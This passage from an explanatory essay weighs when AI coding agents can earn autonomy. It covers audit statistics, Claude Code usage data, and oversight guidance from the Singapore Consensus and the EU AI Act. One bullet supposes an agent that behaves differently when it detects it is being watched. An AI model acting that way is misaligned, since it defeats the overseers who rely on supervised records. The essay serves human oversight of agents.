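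A manager can decide whether the reviews are worth continuing without knowing *r*. If 300 reviews in a row have caught nothing, they probably aren't worth continuing in this example, either because the agent is safe or because the reviewer isn't paying attention. The first would justify giving the agent more autonomy, while the second calls for a better reviewer. Planted test cases or later checks of the results can show which is true.

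Other assumptions are just as fragile:

- **The actions may not be independent.** If 3,000 edits come from 30 sessions, and all the edits in a session rest on the same understanding of the task, the record is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000.
- **The tasks may change.** A record of 2,990 file readings and ten deletions is almost no evidence about deletions, whose failure rate could still be as high as 26%.
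- **The model may change.** Developers replace their models every few months, so an agent may lose its record before it has finished building it. Running the new model on old cases restores some of the evidence, but only for situations that have already come up.
- **The agent may behave differently when it detects that someone is watching.** In that case a record built under supervision is poor evidence about unsupervised work.

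A company with thousands of users can collect 3,000 cases of almost anything in a day, which is an advantage over a single team. But the average across all its users may not reflect a team whose database has an unusual layout.

Once an agent has earned autonomy, the record of its checked actions also stops growing, so someone has to keep auditing it. Suppose it takes 100 actions a day, a person checks 5% of them at random, and an update raises its failure rate to 1%. The audit will take about 20 days on average to find the first failure. The operator should be able to withdraw autonomy quickly, and should also do so on other evidence, such as a complaint or a change of model.

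### What people do as they gain experience

Users of coding agents already adjust autonomy, mostly by feel. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compared users of Claude Code by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users who had completed around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between messages from the user.)

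Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but at least four other explanations fit the same figures.

The first is the default setting. At the time, Claude Code started everyone on manual approval, so part of the rise may be people discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start. Since August 2026, most new users have started in auto mode, so the same curve might look quite different today.

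Interruptions may also rise as a direct result of automatic approval, because a user who sees no prompts can object only by interrupting. Suppose people interrupted 1% of turns when approving by hand and 21% when approval was automatic. If the share of turns with automatic approval then rose from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate would rise from 5% to 9%, even if nobody became more watchful. A gap that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could still explain part of the rise.

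People who reach high session counts may also have worked differently from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

Experienced users may also take on harder work, which needs more correction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows how much such differences can matter. It rated users' expertise in the task at hand, which isn't the same as experience with Claude Code. A prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions and one from a novice about 5, a difference of 140%. Adjusting for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model shrinks the gap to about 40%, so these factors account for most of the raw difference.

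The reasons for interrupting are also mixed. In 32% of cases users supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user had enough to go on or wanted to take the next step personally. The data show that experienced users still watch the agent, but they don't measure how many harmful actions those users failed to stop, so we can't tell whether they watch closely enough.

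Claude Code also stops on its own to consult people, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clear up a vague request in 13%, and to get approval or confirmation in only 11%. Removing approval prompts therefore leaves most of an agent's reasons for consulting people in place. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments, and that features such as its planning mode affect the figures.

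### What official guidance and the law ask for

Anthropic concludes from its data that a rule requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but independent guidance has moved toward the same view.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, acknowledges that people can't approve every step of a long task. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Between those points, it allows for live monitoring, review in batches and oversight assisted by other AI systems. It also recommends that developers use an agent's demonstrated performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, instead of fixing its autonomy permanently. It gives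 no figure for how much good performance is enough, but the arithmetic above can help set one.

Its guidance, all of it voluntary, is more specific about stopping an agent. People should be able to pause, redirect or halt the agent and reverse what it has done, using controls that work outside the agent's reasoning and that it can't tamper with. Monitoring should not rely on the agent's reports about itself.

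Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. It doesn't cover most coding agents. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't generally require people to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

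The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, it moves the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.
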